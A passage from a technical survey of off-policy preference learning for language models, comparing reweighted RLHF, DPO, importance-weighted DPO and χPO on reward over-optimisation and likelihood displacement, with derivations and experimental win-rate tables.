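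In single runs with Pythia 1B, standard RLHF had a win rate of 59.6 per cent. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 after two rounds and 71.7 after three. The gap between 67.5 and 68.6 is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues do not report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. Varying the exponent between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0 to 74.3 per cent with no clear trend.

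The better evidence comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used the weights unmodified. Standard training stalled because the small reward model was accurate only near the initial policy. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

### Collecting new comparisons instead

Reweighting can't supply judgements of responses that the early model never generated. The alternative is to collect new comparisons in every round, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, again using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

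Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the model had drifted far enough, but in later rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, so old comparisons remained useful without importance weights.

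Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the language model from its initial version in each round. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. OCRM also continues from the previous round, but it still improved. Its KL penalty was much stronger, which may have kept the model from drifting too far before each correction.

### Direct preference optimisation

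*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀:

π\*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β log(π\*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) + β log Z(x)

A policy therefore implies a reward for every response. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

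−log σ( β log(π(a₊|x) / π₀(a₊|x)) − β log(π(a₋|x) / π₀(a₋|x)) )

The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. A constant added to both rewards also cancels, so DPO doesn't have the problem that a baseline solves in IPS.

However, the loss depends only on the ratio between the two importance weights, so both responses can become less likely without the loss increasing. The table shows this for two responses that each had a probability of 0.01 under the old model, with β = 0.1.

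| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.693 |
| Raises one, lowers the other | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.975 | 0.626 |
| Lowers both | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.99975 | 0.626 |
| Lowers both, the rejected one further | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.99979 | 0.555 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it almost never produces the response that people preferred. The loss also does not directly limit which other responses receive the freed probability.

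### When both responses become less likely

Researchers call a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces such falls to the way DPO limits drift. Near the start of training, DPO's loss acts like a reward for widening the gap between the two log-ratios plus a penalty on the square of that gap. The gradient of this penalty matches that of the KL penalty on responses from the current model, but not on old responses, where part of it pushes down the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

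They also found that the average of π/π₀ fell steadily during training with a weighted version of DPO. The logged responses were therefore becoming less likely on average, but this average combines preferred and rejected responses.

The result resembles a policy that avoids logged actions, because in both cases probability moves to responses that the data don't cover. But an IPS learner with positive losses can reduce its estimated loss simply by making logged actions less likely. Lowering the probability of both responses in proportion doesn't change the DPO loss, which falls only when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Adding a constant to the rewards can stop an IPS learner from avoiding logged actions, but in DPO the constant cancels.

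### Importance-weighted DPO

Nguyen and colleagues multiply the DPO loss by the same pair weight that OCRM uses. They call the general method IS-DAAs and the DPO version IS-DPO. Without a cap, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh comparisons from the current model, if π₀ generated the logged responses.

Here the weights depend on the policy being trained, so propensity overfitting is again a danger. The DPO loss is always positive, so a learner that could adjust the weights would bring the weighted loss to zero by giving both logged responses zero probability. Nguyen and colleagues describe the weight as a multiplier on each update, which avoids this incentive if training treats the weight as a constant.

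The method caps the weight at a maximum ε to limit variance. The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and ε, but the method as described requires the smaller. The best cap tested was about 2.7, with a win rate of about 92 per cent on summaries. A higher cap let a few comparisons dominate the updates.

Llama 3.2 3B was trained on summaries, and a gold reward model scored the outputs. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, and it stayed much closer to the initial model.

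Nguyen and colleagues compare this weighting to early stopping. As the model moves away from the logged responses, the weights on those responses shrink, and so do the updates. The method prevents damage mainly by learning less from old comparisons. This is sensible, but it provides no new information about the responses the model now writes.

An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), multiplies the loss by the current probabilities of the two responses but does not divide by their old probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this corrects for drift only if the old model chose uniformly among all responses. In their experiments, WPO beat DPO on summaries with three of the four models but did worse than DPO with both chatbot models.

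### Penalising the variance of the weights

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. They replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the importance weights. For a policy that always gives one particular response, the two penalties are log(1/p) and 1/p − 1:

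| Propensity of the response | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 9,999 |

Huang and colleagues' definition includes a factor of ½, which would halve the last column. When the propensity falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the old model supplies a hundredth as much evidence about the response. The KL penalty only doubles, while the chi-squared penalty grows about a hundredfold.

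The chi-squared divergence also limits how far a reward model's errors can mislead the policy. The average error on the new policy's responses is the weighted average of the errors on the old model's responses, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most

√C × √MSE, where C = E[w²] = 1 + Var(w)

MSE is the reward model's mean squared error on the old model's responses. If the reward model's typical error on those responses is 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for the policy in the second row of the table and 1 for the policy in the third.

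Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Wherever DPO uses the logarithm of an importance weight, χPO uses

φ(w) = w + log w

The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the second from a KL penalty, which χPO keeps. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy could give some responses a probability of zero, making it impossible to work out their rewards from the policy.

The extra term limits how much a policy can favour a rare response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's weights can reach e¹⁰ (about 22,000) under the KL penalty, but cannot exceed 11 under χPO's penalty.

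χPO does less about likelihood displacement on the logged pairs themselves. For the last three policies in the DPO table, its losses are 0.559, 0.626 and 0.554. It now prefers raising the good response to lowering both in proportion, but the last policy still has a slight advantage, because φ(w) is almost the same as log w when w is small.

χPO penalises moving the freed probability to one rare response much more heavily than DPO does. If the last policy moved nearly all of it to a response with an old probability of 0.0001, DPO would imply a reward of about 0.9 for that response relative to one whose probability hadn't changed. χPO would imply a reward of about 1,000, far outside any reasonable range. The theory excludes policies that imply such extreme rewards, but the algorithm enforces this condition less strictly because it only clips the difference in implied reward between the two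 logged responses.

### What the coverage guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of a comparison policy π\* by at most a constant times

√( C\* log N / n )

C\* is the value of C for π\*, N is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of comparisons. The limit depends on how well the old responses cover π\* rather than every policy the learner might consider. The guarantee for implicit exploration has the same advantage. A comparison policy with C\* = 100 needs 50 times as much data as one with C\* = 2.

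DPO has no such guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO's error shrinks as 1/log n whatever the value of β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. With 10,000 comparisons, these rates are about 0.11 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The bound requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy for the penalised objective, and the best β depends on C\*, which nobody knows in advance. The bound's constant also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and for rewards between 0 and 5 it includes a factor of e¹⁰. The bound therefore explains why χPO should be robust but doesn't give a usable error estimate.

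### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and report the following win rates, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

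The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training is long or the penalty is weak. Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO somewhat, because it adds a second penalty to DPO's. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive than DPO to a bad choice of settings, but it doesn't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

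Nguyen and colleagues tested χPO independently. In their summarisation experiments, with β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided over-optimisation. Their results on general instructions, with β = 0.05, were mixed. The first two columns give win rates on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, according to a reward model and a GPT judge. The other columns are for models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested on two standard benchmarks.

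| Method | Reward model | GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO plus imitation of preferred responses | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO led on three of the four measures, and χPO led on the other. Imitating preferred responses, the most direct remedy for likelihood displacement, didn't improve on DPO. One judge ranked the length penalty second and the other ranked it last, so we can have little confidence in small differences between the other methods.

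The dialogue results are also a poor test of the theory behind the weights. IS-DPO divides by the fine-tuned Llama model's probabilities, which aren't the true propensities because other models wrote the responses in Anthropic's dataset. OCRM also requires the developer to know how likely the original model was to write each response, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation. Many public preference datasets don't record this probability.
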